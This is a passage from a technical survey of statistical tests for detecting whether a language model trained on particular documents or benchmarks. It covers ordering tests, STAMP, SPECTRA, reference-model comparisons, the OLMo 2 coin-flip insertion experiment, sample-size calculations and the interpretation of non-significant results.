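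They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. After a second experiment with fewer copies, they put the threshold for detection at around four copies, although the test detected some sets that appeared only twice.

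The test can work only if the training data keeps the questions in their published order. That order is lost if a developer stores each question as a separate document and shuffles them, or collects them from a website with one question per page. Rastogi and colleagues scattered their questions individually, so an ordering test would have had no published order to detect.

The test also requires the original order to have been random. Oren and colleagues ran it on two models that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2 XL, which is older than the benchmark, and BioMedLM, which trained only on medical literature. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for at least one model. At a significance level of 0.05, chance alone would produce five or six. The rest probably had some structure in their order, such as neighbouring questions on the same topic. Benchmark creators can prevent this by shuffling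 the questions before release and saying that they did.

Tests of four open models on seven other benchmarks gave 28 p-values, only one of which was below 0.05. Mistral 7B had a p-value of 0.001 on the easy portion of ARC. Multiplying this by 28 to allow for the number of tests gives 0.028, and Oren and colleagues treat the result as borderline.

### Random choice, shared keys and private copies

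The rank bound requires the published version to be chosen at random. It is not guaranteed if the owner reads five versions and publishes the best one, or draws one at random and then corrects it. Later corrections could easily happen with STAMP. Of 40 researchers who reviewed rephrased versions of their own abstracts, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major edits. If they edited only the published version, it would differ in quality from the private ones. Owners can avoid this by editing every version to the same standard before drawing one.

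A developer may also suspect that the owner wrote the alternatives after publication and made them worse on purpose. Before publishing, the owner can deposit all the versions with a third party or post a cryptographic hash of them, which won't match if anyone later alters the files.

A less obvious weakness of STAMP is that Rastogi and colleagues made the random choice only once per benchmark, so all 1,000 published questions carry the same key. If the owner keeps five private versions of the whole benchmark, the published one has a one-in-six chance of being the easiest to predict for a model that has seen none of them, so the rank bound alone cannot give a p-value below 0.17. The t-test's much smaller p-values depend on the further assumption that no key makes the text easier to predict across many questions at once.

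The keys affect vocabulary somewhat, since the word-count AUC of 0.57 between the public and private versions of GSM8K is about five standard errors above chance. A key's preferred words may be easier for a model to predict. If the choice of keys shifted the average difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.05, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences, a nominal 5% test on 1,000 questions would have a false-positive rate of about 19%. The results on unseen data suggest that the keys in this study had no large effect, but another owner's keys might.

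The remedy is to draw the published version separately for each document, with fresh keys, which STAMP allows. The auditor can then replace the t-test with an exact test by randomly redrawing the "public" version of every document thousands of times and counting how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

The private versions must also stay private. If a developer trains on all the versions, the difference between them shrinks or disappears, and the test may miss the contamination. This makes a false exclusion more likely, but not a false accusation. Versions can leak during the audit, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the private versions, which it might use to train its next model. Owners of random strings can draw new ones for each audit. Owners of rephrased text can produce more versions with new keys, as long as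 they still have the same rephrasing model and settings.

### Quotation and copying

Even with a perfectly random draw, the published version can influence other text. Rastogi and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem for STAMP, because the private versions have the same meaning and would benefit equally. This is true if people discuss a question's content, but a forum post that quotes the published wording makes that wording more familiar to the model and has much less effect on the private versions.

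Occasional quotation on other websites will rarely affect the test result much. If they quoted 20 of 1,000 questions, and this shifted each one's difference by a standard deviation, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations and t by about 0.6. Training on a complete copy from another site would have the same effect as training on the original. That would still be contamination, but the test result wouldn't show that the developer took the dataset from its owner.

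Extensive quotation, close copies and rewritten passages make a positive score harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues argue that such a score can reflect exposure to a whole family of related texts, and is therefore not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. Choosing the published version at random rules out the explanation that its wording was easier to begin with, but it doesn't identify the page the model learned that wording from. A hidden canary is less vulnerable to this problem because people are unlikely to quote a string they never see.

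### Text that is already public

Owners cannot use STAMP on text they have already released. If they rephrase an old benchmark now, the test again compares human writing with machine writing. They can publish a randomly chosen new version, but the result will only apply to models trained after that version's release.

Some old text contains random choices that nobody made for an audit. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, look for hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and shortened web links in the suspect documents. For each one they generate 127 random strings of the same format, combine several membership scores to rank the real string among them, and test whether the ranks are evenly spread. In experiments on Pythia and OLMo models with 100 identifiers per dataset, the test detected all 31 combinations of model and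 training data they tried and flagged none of the seven that involved unused data.

The Stack Exchange result for the largest Pythia model is puzzling. The combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001 for the training text, yet none of the six scores separated real from generated identifiers in that text with an AUC above 0.51, and the AUCs for unused Stack Exchange text were slightly higher on average. A combined test on the unused text would help to show whether the test was detecting training or something else, but the main results don't include one.

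The generated strings must match the real ones exactly in format. Rossi and colleagues found that using capital letters instead of lower case was enough to produce false positives. The real strings may also appear outside the suspect documents. Wei, Wang and Jia note that some hashes, such as the one for an empty file, are common in code and error messages. A model could have memorized such a hash from those sources, so an auditor should exclude identifiers that a web search finds on other sites.

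Most benchmarks have few identifiers of this kind. For GSM8K, Rossi and colleagues treat the numbers in each problem as the random part and generate new problems by changing them consistently. After they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 100 such problems, the test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. But people chose the published numbers, and people tend to choose round numbers and ones that divide neatly. Unless the generated numbers follow the same pattern, a model could assign higher probability to the published ones without having trained on them.

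Zhang, Das and colleagues accept one other kind of evidence for text that is already public, the model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage. They treat this as a form of ranking, in which the passage comes first among all the plausible continuations of a prompt. If all the continuations were equally likely beforehand, the false-positive rate would be at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations, that is one in a million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but a long, unpredictable passage has an enormous number of them. Few models can reproduce a benchmark question that appeared only once in their training data, so this method mainly detects text that appeared many times.

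## Adding a second model, and how many documents are needed

Most text that auditors want to test is already public, so its owner can no longer choose the published wording at random. An auditor can still improve the comparison by scoring each document with both the target model and a reference model, which removes the need to find or write another text of equal difficulty.

Suppose the target model gives a hard chemistry question a mean log-probability of −3.10 nats per token and an easy geography question −1.42, while the reference model gives them −3.15 and −1.46. The target's scores for the two questions differ by 1.68 nats per token. Subtracting the reference's scores leaves 0.05 for the chemistry question and 0.04 for the geography one, which removes nearly all of the difference due to difficulty.

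In symbols, if $L_T(x)$ and $L_R(x)$ are a document's mean log-probabilities under the target and the reference, then

$$L_T(x)-L_R(x)=\delta(x)+g(x)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the effect of training the target on $x$, and $g(x)$ covers every other reason why the target predicts $x$ better than the reference does. The average of $g$ is rarely zero. A larger model predicts almost everything better, and a model with more medical text in its training data predicts medical text better. An auditor who simply tested whether the average difference was above zero would flag almost any collection if the target was the stronger model. The auditor therefore still needs documents that neither model trained on, to estimate $g$. These can be harder or easier than the suspect documents, but $g$ must have the same average for both.

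Papers use "ratio" for different versions of this comparison. Banaei and colleagues call the difference above the reference ratio, because subtracting logarithms gives the logarithm of a ratio. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use a similar name for one model's loss divided by the other's. Division gave an AUC of 0.81 and subtraction 0.76 on synthetic text that they had used to fine-tune a Pythia model for ten passes.

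### Score ratios in SPECTRA

*Perturb Your Data*, by Shetty and colleagues, presents SPECTRA, which combines a reference model with a rewritten copy. Like STAMP, it requires the owner to prepare before publication. A large Llama model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and a reference model computes the Min-K%++ score of the original and of each paraphrase. The owner draws one paraphrase at random, with much higher probabilities for those whose scores are close to the original's, then publishes that paraphrase and keeps the original private.

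To test a model $M$, the auditor computes the ratio

$$r(x,x';M)=\frac{f(x';M)}{f(x;M)}$$

for each document, where $f$ is the Min-K%++ score, $x$ is the private original and $x'$ is the published paraphrase. The null hypothesis is that the mean ratio is the same under the target and the reference. Min-K%++ scores are negative here, so training on the paraphrase moves its score towards zero and lowers the ratio. If the reference scores the original at −1.00 and the paraphrase at −1.02, the ratio is 1.02. If the target scores them at −1.10 and −0.99, the ratio is 0.90 and the paired difference is −0.12. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the mean difference is below zero.

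PaCoST is valid only if a model that has seen neither version of a document has no tendency to score one version higher than the other. SPECTRA allows such a tendency but requires it to be the same in the target and reference models.

Shetty and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They continued its training on the published paraphrases and 5 billion tokens of other text, and used the original model to check for false positives. The reference was a larger Pythia model for three of the sources and OLMo 1B for PeS2o, a collection of academic papers. The p-values were:

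| Source | Documents | Model trained on the paraphrases | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 500 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 500 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Hacker News | 500 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| PeS2o | 216 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

Shetty and colleagues report a detection only if the p-value is below 0.0001, and at that threshold all eight results are correct. For each source, 100 to 150 documents were enough to get a p-value below it. They also ran STAMP on the same sources. At the 0.05 level, STAMP detected training on PubMed and Hacker News but missed Wikipedia and PeS2o, and it wrongly flagged Wikipedia for the original model.

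The last column of the table suggests a problem with the test, because p-values for unused data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shetty and colleagues also ran the PeS2o test on five other models that were too old to have been trained on the documents, and got p-values of 0.08, 0.04, 0.003, 0.33 and 0.02. Of the nine results for unused data, the median is 0.02 and six are below 0.05, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Six of the nine results use the same PeS2o documents, so they are not independent, but the test clearly produces small p-values too often.

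The strict threshold masks this problem but does not solve it. If the average difference behind the p-value of 0.003 for PeS2o stayed the same, about 400 documents would lower it below 0.0001, and 500 would lower it to about 0.00001. The owner of a larger archive could then accuse a developer who had never used it.

Much of the bias seems to come from the choice of reference. Shetty and colleagues repeated the PeS2o test with three other reference models:

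| Reference model | Model trained on the paraphrases | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.59 |
| OLMo 7B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 |

The reference that gave the strongest detection also gave the most biased result on unused data. This is because changing the reference shifts the t-statistics of the original and trained models by similar amounts. Converting the p-values back to t-statistics shows that the trained model's t was about 3.8 to 4.6 higher than the original model's with every reference. An auditor who has an untrained version of the target therefore learns more from this gap than from either p-value.

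The choice of score matters even more. When Shetty and colleagues replaced Min-K%++ with loss, the original model had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for all four sources, so even the strict threshold would have produced four false accusations. Publishing the highest-scoring paraphrase caused the opposite problem, giving the original model a p-value of 1.00 on every source. The highest score of ten under the reference model is probably due in part to that model's quirks. Another model will tend to score the same paraphrase lower, which can hide the effect of training.

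The experiment also has no model trained on the 5 billion tokens of other text without the paraphrases, so part of the gap between the trained and original models could come from that text rather than from exposure to the documents.

### The same sentence under two model families

An auditor can use a reference model that was trained on the suspect text if they know how often the text appeared in each model's training data. Nik Khah used this idea to get the earlier result that the number of copies explains under 1% of the variation in the loss difference. Unlike the one-word edits in the same study, which compare two different sentences, this design compares two models on the same sentence.

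For each of the 747 sentences, Nik Khah subtracted the loss under a Pythia model from the loss under an OLMo 2 model of similar size, and compared this with the difference in the number of copies in their training data, on a logarithmic scale. The copy counts differ enough between the two corpora to make this comparison possible. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo 2's data and ten times in Pythia's, while one from the *Sherlock Holmes* stories appeared five times in OLMo 2's and fourteen times in Pythia's.

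A sentence's difficulty cancels only if the same sentences are difficult for both families. But the families divide text into different tokens, and one may have lower loss on an author for reasons unrelated to the number of copies. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book, and obtained p-values by shuffling the loss differences within each book 5,000 times. For the models with about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was −0.084 (p = 0.016). The negative sign means that the family with more copies of a sentence tended to have the lower loss on it. For the 12- and 13-billion-parameter pair, the correlation was −0.065 (p = 0.067), but Nik Khah ran these models at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise and could have weakened the result.

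Comparing whole books would have suggested a far stronger effect, since the correlation across the six books' medians was −0.94 for the smaller pair of models. With only six points, it is hard to distinguish memorisation from a model family's general preference for certain authors. Memorisation usually increases with model size, but the correlation was only −0.49 for the larger pair. Because the uncertainty is large, this is only weak evidence that the pattern reflects the families' preferences. An auditor who tests a single book or website with a reference from another model family cannot make the within-book comparison, and could easily mistake such a preference for evidence of training.

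### A training run with and without the documents

The ideal reference is the target model retrained on the same data without the suspect documents. Banaei and colleagues came very close to this in their October 2026 coin-flip experiment.

The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a second stage called mid-training. During mid-training the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, falls to zero. The institute published the data, the random seed that fixes its order, and the model from the start of mid-training. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order and repeated mid-training, replacing only 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks of text with their own documents. Their control was the institute's released run with the same seed, which was trained on the same text in the same order except for those chunks.

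The documents came mainly from arXiv, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues grouped them by source and length, sorted them by how well the starting model predicted them, and paired neighbours in the list. For each of 7,814 pairs, a coin flip decided which document went into the training data. They also searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for passages of at least 40 words shared with the documents meant to be new to the model, and removed 156 candidates.

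They define a document's gain as its mean log-probability under the new model minus that under the control. The paired difference is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's. Across the 4,832 pairs of new documents in which the inserted one appeared once, the mean difference is the 0.0221 nats per token mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). One exposure therefore made a document's tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs.

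### The number of pairs

The standardised effect, $d_z$, was 0.71. Given $d_z$, an auditor can work out how many pairs a test needs. With $n$ pairs, the t-statistic averages about $d_z\sqrt n$ and varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a t of at least 1.645. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the average t must be 0.842 above that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to power calculations, lists both values. Setting the average t equal to their sum gives

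$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{d_z^2}=\frac{6.19}{d_z^2}$$

With a $d_z$ of 0.71, this is 12.3, so the auditor needs 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues made the same calculation for two reference models that an outsider could more realistically obtain. The first is another of the institute's training runs, with the same data in a different order, which stands in for a model that the auditor retrains from the published recipe. The second is the published model from the start of mid-training.

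| Reference model | $d_z$ | AUC for single documents | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run with the same seed | 0.71 | 0.767 | 13 |
| Retrained with another seed | 0.68 | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published model from before mid-training | 0.27 | 0.603 | 87 |

The rounded 0.27 gives 85 pairs, and the 87 presumably comes from the unrounded value.

Changing the order of the data requires only one extra pair because it adds little noise. On documents that neither run trained on, the two seeds differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. But the retrained reference had exactly the right data. An auditor who has to guess the developer's data would have a worse reference, and for most commercial models could not train one.

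Without a reference model, the signal was much weaker. Loss had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K%++ had 0.559. The best score that used only the target model averaged $\log p-\mu_t$, the numerator of Min-K%++'s $z_t$, over all tokens and had an AUC of 0.566. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, an unpaired test would need about 2,700 documents per group with loss, 280 with Min-K%++, and 220 with the best score. Pairing documents by difficulty should reduce these numbers, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

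The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed in small samples because it replaces the t-distribution with a normal one. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises using the exact calculation for samples smaller than about 30 per group. For normally distributed differences with a $d_z$ of 0.71, the exact calculation gives 14 pairs instead of 13. The real differences were not normal, and when Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 of their actual pairs, the test was significant in 81% of the draws.

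If the differences were normally distributed, a $d_z$ of 0.71 would put about 76% of the pairs in the right order, not 85.4%, so a minority of extreme pairs must be inflating the standard deviation. An auditor could therefore use a simpler test that ignores the sizes of the differences and counts how many suspect documents gained more than their partners. With 13 pairs, a count of 10 or more is significant at the 5% level, and the test would reach that count about 89% of the time if each pair had an 85.4% chance of being in the right order.

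Halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed. A stricter threshold also increases that number. At Shetty and colleagues' threshold of 0.0001, the 1.645 in the formula becomes 3.72, which multiplies the requirement by about 3.4. The published model then requires about 290 pairs instead of 87.

The practical primer *Equivalence Tests* points out that $d_z$ has no standard values for small, medium and large effects. An auditor therefore has to take $d_z$ from an experiment with a similar model, reference and kind of document. An auditor who assumed a $d_z$ of 0.71 for a test without a reference model would choose a sample far too small to detect training.

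### Documents that gain without being used

The documents that Banaei and colleagues kept out of the training data also became more predictable. Held-out arXiv papers gained an average of 0.0421 nats per token relative to the control, almost twice the 0.0232 difference between inserted arXiv papers and their partners. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and held-out StackExchange posts gained 0.0066.

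They call this effect domain spillover. Of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, 60.8 million came from arXiv papers, and a model that trains on more scientific papers gets better at predicting other scientific papers. Among the smaller sources, the size of the gain did not follow the number of inserted tokens. Some of the gain could also come from differences between the runs, such as the number of processors and the software that computed the model's attention. But arXiv had both the most inserted text and by far the largest gain, which suggests that the data was the main cause.

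Comparing partners from the same source removes the spillover on average. An auditor who instead tested whether the inserted documents' gains were above zero would have estimated an effect about twice as large as the real one.

The test does worse when the documents being compared come from different sources. Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 arXiv papers and tested them against StackExchange posts. They had inserted neither the papers nor the posts into the training data, but the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, even with an almost perfect reference.

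The same mismatch can hide real training. Inserted StackExchange posts gained about 0.032 nats per token, of which 0.0066 was spillover and 0.0251 was the training effect. ArXiv papers that the model never saw gained more. An auditor who tested the posts against those papers would usually find a difference in the wrong direction, and might report that the developer had not used the posts.

These figures measure the problem, described earlier, with using a previous version of the audited model as a control. Only held-out documents from the same field can reveal the spillover.

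Niu and colleagues derive a limit on the error that such a mismatch can add. They compare the real distribution of scores with an ideal one in which suspect and held-out documents are interchangeable when the developer used neither. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.03 between the two distributions, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of at most 8%. But the 0.03 applies to all the scores taken together, so small mismatches in each document add up over a large collection and can make the limit useless. In one of their experiments, the held-out set contained too many medical records with long answers. When 10% of the suspect records were members, more than 10% of the records that their procedure identified as members were non-members, which exceeded its target.

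### Repetition, forgetting and further training

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and detecting single papers became much easier:

| Copies | Mean difference (nats per token) | $d_z$ | Papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% |
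| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% |

With 32 copies, the mean difference was 0.73. $d_z$ grew more slowly than the mean because the differences also varied more from paper to paper. There were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, so the detection rates are rough. The sample-size formula gives 17 pairs for one copy and 8 for two. For larger effects it gives two or three pairs, but a one-sided sign-flip test at the 5% level needs at least five, however large the effect.

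Scoring only the final model hides forgetting, because documents inserted early in mid-training had about the same effect at the end as documents inserted late. Banaei and colleagues therefore scored every document under 24 versions of the model saved during the run. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21% remained at the end. Those inserted after step 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217, but 82% remained. Both groups ended at about 0.018. The early documents had a larger peak effect because the learning rate was still high, and the model then had more time to forget them.

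Averaged over all insertion times, 68% of the peak remained after 2 to 4 billion further tokens and 19% after 25 to 34 billion. The first saved version came an average of 495 steps after a document's insertion, so the true peak was higher than the measured one and both percentages are too high.

A document seen early in training affects the model more strongly, but the model then has longer to forget it. The balance between these effects depends on the learning rate schedule, so it may not hold for other models. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that questions seen early in training had the smallest remaining effect, and that with enough further training even 12 copies of a benchmark question could stop having a significant effect on accuracy.

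OLMo 2's first training stage was 80 times as long as mid-training, and Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat it. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about a document that the model saw once near the beginning of training. If a fifth of the final effect remained and the spread of the differences stayed the same, the test would need 25 times as many pairs, or about 310 with an ideal reference.

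Developers usually train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and the control through the institute's full procedure, which trains on example answers, then on pairs of answers marked as better and worse, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The mean difference fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after the example answers, rose to 0.0199 after the preference training, and ended at 0.0196, or 89% of its original size. $d_z$ fell to 0.55, so the test needs 21 pairs instead of 13. These figures assume that the reference has had the same further training. Comparing a chat model with a base model would add all the effects of that training to $g$.

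### Why the same evidence cannot identify single documents

Thirteen pairs can be enough to detect training on a collection, but the same scores provide little evidence about any one document. Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate, using the control run as reference and one threshold for all sources. Training shifted the scores of nearly all the documents by a small amount, so no separate group had obviously high scores.

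Few of the documents flagged in a wide search would be members. If one candidate in 500 was in the training data, 1,000,000 candidates would include 2,000 members. The test would flag 76 of these and almost 10,000 non-members, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be members. If half the candidates were members, 79% of the flagged documents would be members.

Dividing each document's difference by an estimate of its token-level noise raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each group of documents instead raised it to 16.5%, and doing both raised it to 31.4%. Most of the improvement from separate thresholds came from StackExchange. A single threshold has to be high enough to exclude arXiv papers that gained from spillover, and StackExchange posts seldom reach it. With separate thresholds, the plain difference detected 52% of the inserted StackExchange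 posts but only 5.5% of the full-length arXiv papers.

Niu and colleagues also found it easier to detect members in a collection than to identify them individually. For pretraining data, their test combined several membership scores instead of using a reference model, and it relied on a set of documents whose membership they already knew. They tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on collections of scientific papers in which half the papers were members. The test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. A procedure for identifying individual members, meant to keep false identifications below 10%, identified fewer than 10% of them.

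Non-members in a suspect collection make detection harder. If a developer used only half of the collection, the mean difference is half as large and the test needs about four times as many pairs. Niu and colleagues used a test that compares the whole distribution of scores instead of just the mean, so it can also respond to a few unusually high scores. On the synthetic fine-tuning text, it still detected only 9% to 26% of the collections in which one document in ten was a member.

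### Adjusting the number for a real audit

Suppose an auditor has only the published model from before mid-training as a reference, and suspects that the developer used about half of the collection. The auditor then needs about 350 pairs instead of 87, or nearly 1,200 at a threshold of 0.0001, and the pairs must be independent of one another.

The developer's copy may also differ in format from the auditor's. Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as text from LaTeX files. When they scored the same papers as text from PDFs, the effect was 35% as large, with a confidence interval from 10% to 53%. If the spread of the differences stayed the same, an auditor with the wrong format would need about eight times as many pairs.

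Short texts carry less evidence. The AUC was 0.587 for the first 16 tokens of long arXiv papers and 0.726 for the first 4,096. Under the bell-curve assumption, an unpaired test would need about 130 short extracts in each group to match 17 long ones. Text beyond 4,096 tokens added almost nothing. Most benchmark questions are closer in length to the short extracts, so the 13-pair figure, which comes from a mixture of papers, web pages and posts, is probably too low for them.

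Detection was easier than it would normally be, partly because each inserted document started at the beginning of a chunk, exactly as it did when Banaei and colleagues scored it. In ordinary training, a document can start anywhere in a chunk. The researchers chose the reference ratio in advance, but not the collection-level tests, the separate thresholds, or the analyses of forgetting and further training. Those results and the estimate of 13 pairs need confirmation in a new experiment.

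All the measurements come from one model with 1 billion parameters and one late stage of its training. Larger models may retain more. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi et al.) reports that the average AUC of perplexity, without a reference model, rose from 0.60 for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.67 at 13 billion, but only to 0.69 at 32 billion. It did not match documents by difficulty, and nobody has yet repeated the coin-flip experiment on a larger model to see whether $d_z$ grows in the same way.

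## What a non-significant result says

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced PaCoST, a test based on a model's confidence in original and paraphrased questions, describe a non-significant result in two ways. In the text, they write that a p-value of 0.05 or more means "no statistically significant evidence of contamination", which is correct. In the algorithm that summarises the method, they conclude from the same p-value that the benchmark "is not Contaminated". This is a claim about the training data, and it doesn't follow from the test result, because a test can also fail to reach significance when the developer did use the benchmark but the sample was too small, or the scores too noisy, to show it.

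Medical researchers often make the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference they cared about existed. A test at the 5% level has the same chance when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two cases. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed the cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

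Defenders of significance testing accept this point. *Statistical significance and its critics*, which argues against abandoning such tests, attributes some of the confusion to the labels "reject" and "accept". Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the theory, used "accept" only as shorthand for "do not reject". An algorithm that outputs either "contaminated" or "not contaminated" is easy to misread in the same way.

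### How often a test misses real training

Suppose an auditor has 20 pairs and uses an earlier published version of the model as the reference. In the OLMo 2 experiment, that kind of reference gave a standardised effect ($d_z$) of 0.27. If the developer trained on the whole collection and the effect is the same size, t will average 0.27 × √20, or 1.21. With 20 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level is significant when t is at least 1.73. t will reach that value about 32% of the time, so the test will miss the training about two times in three.

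The table gives the chance of missing real training for other sample sizes. The last column assumes that training on only half the documents halves the mean difference and leaves the spread unchanged.

| Pairs | Developer used every document | Developer used half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 86% |
| 50 | 41% | 76% |
| 87 | 20% | 65% |
| 200 | 2% | 40% |

If the developer left the dataset out of training and nothing biases the comparison, the test gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. With 20 pairs, that result is only about 1.4 times as likely if the developer left the dataset out as if the developer trained on it. With 87 pairs, it is almost five times as likely. *Replication of null results* makes the general point that a null result becomes more ambiguous as power falls.

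A non-significant result can even be evidence that the developer used the dataset. The American Statistical Association's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) says that a large p-value is no evidence for the null hypothesis, since "many other hypotheses may be equally or more consistent with the observed data". In the 20-pair audit, the other hypothesis is that training shifted the average t to 1.21. An observed t of 0.6 has a p-value of 0.28, but it lies about halfway between 0 and 1.21, so it fits both hypotheses about equally well. An observed t of 1.0 has a p-value of 0.17, but it is about 1.6 times as probable if the developer used the dataset as if it did not.

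Auditors sometimes interpret a null result by calculating the test's power as if the observed effect were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of power calculations to interpret results "fundamentally flawed". As University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains, power at the observed effect depends entirely on the p-value. In a one-sided test with a large sample, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.28 gives about 14%. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered, even if the sample was large enough to rule out any plausible effect.

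Taking the effect size from another experiment, as in the table, avoids this circularity, but the calculation still leaves out the auditor's observed result. Suppose a test with 87 pairs, and therefore 80% power, gives t = 1.5 and a non-significant p-value of 0.07. Yet the estimated $d_z$ is 0.16, more than half the effect of training, and the upper 95% limit is 0.34, above the full effect. A statistics guide from East Carolina University recommends a sample-size calculation before the study or, failing that, the width of the confidence interval. It calls power at a relevant effect size "a poor third choice" and power at the observed effect size "pathetic".

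### Training that the tests missed

Missed detections also happen in practice. When Shetty and colleagues tested PaCoST on two versions of a Pythia model, they also ran LLM Dataset Inference on both, using held-out documents from the same five sources. The p-values were:

| Source | Model that had not trained on the documents | Model that had |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.604 | 0.775 |
| Hacker News | 0.395 | 0.022 |
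| ArXiv | 0.781 | 0.083 |
| Common Crawl | 0.642 | 0.045 |
| Reddit | 0.437 | 0.064 |

At the 0.05 level, the test detected two of the five datasets. An auditor who took the other three results as proof that those datasets were not used would have been wrong about all three. At the method's own threshold of 0.1, the test detected four. It missed PubMed at both thresholds, and the p-value for PubMed was higher in the model that had trained on it.

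Together, the five results are stronger evidence than most of them are separately. Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values into one, gives 0.006 for the model that had trained on the documents. Altman and Bland describe a similar case in medicine. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had reached significance, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. In an audit, the combined p-value is evidence that the developer used at least one of the five datasets, but it doesn't identify which. Fisher's method also requires the five results to be independent, and they may not be, because they all come from the same pair of models.

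The 2026 audit by Zarzecki and colleagues includes seven medical models trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. LLM Dataset Inference missed the training in all seven. CoDeC, which measures how other examples from a dataset affect the model's confidence, did no better:

| Model | LLM Dataset Inference p-value | CoDeC score |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.25 | 0.00 |
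| Meditron3 8B | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Meditron3 9B | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Meerkat 7B | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Meerkat 8B | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Neeto 8B | 0.83 | 0.52 |

CoDeC counts a score below 0.6 as evidence against training, so four of its results were false exclusions. Three more were inconclusive. Training only on the answers could explain some of the misses, but the audit didn't test this. On MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training data in four of the seven models.

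The audit also missed the Common Crawl portion of the Pile in all four Pythia models, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00, although the paper's text reports success at every model size. Maini and colleagues had easily detected that portion in their original experiments. Zarzecki and colleagues used smaller models, four membership scores instead of 52, and only 250 documents from each set to fit the weights. Any of these changes could have weakened the test.

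Across the whole audit, LLM Dataset Inference missed 25 of the 48 cases in which developers had used the data. Those 25 misses made up 23% of its 107 negative verdicts. Developers had used the data in 33% of all the cases tested, so a negative verdict lowered the probability of use only from 33% to 23% for this mix of models and datasets.

### Gemma 3 and GSM8K

Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the two methods to models with undisclosed training data: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every family except Gemma 3 on the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma 3 also had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the other families. They infer from these results that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split.

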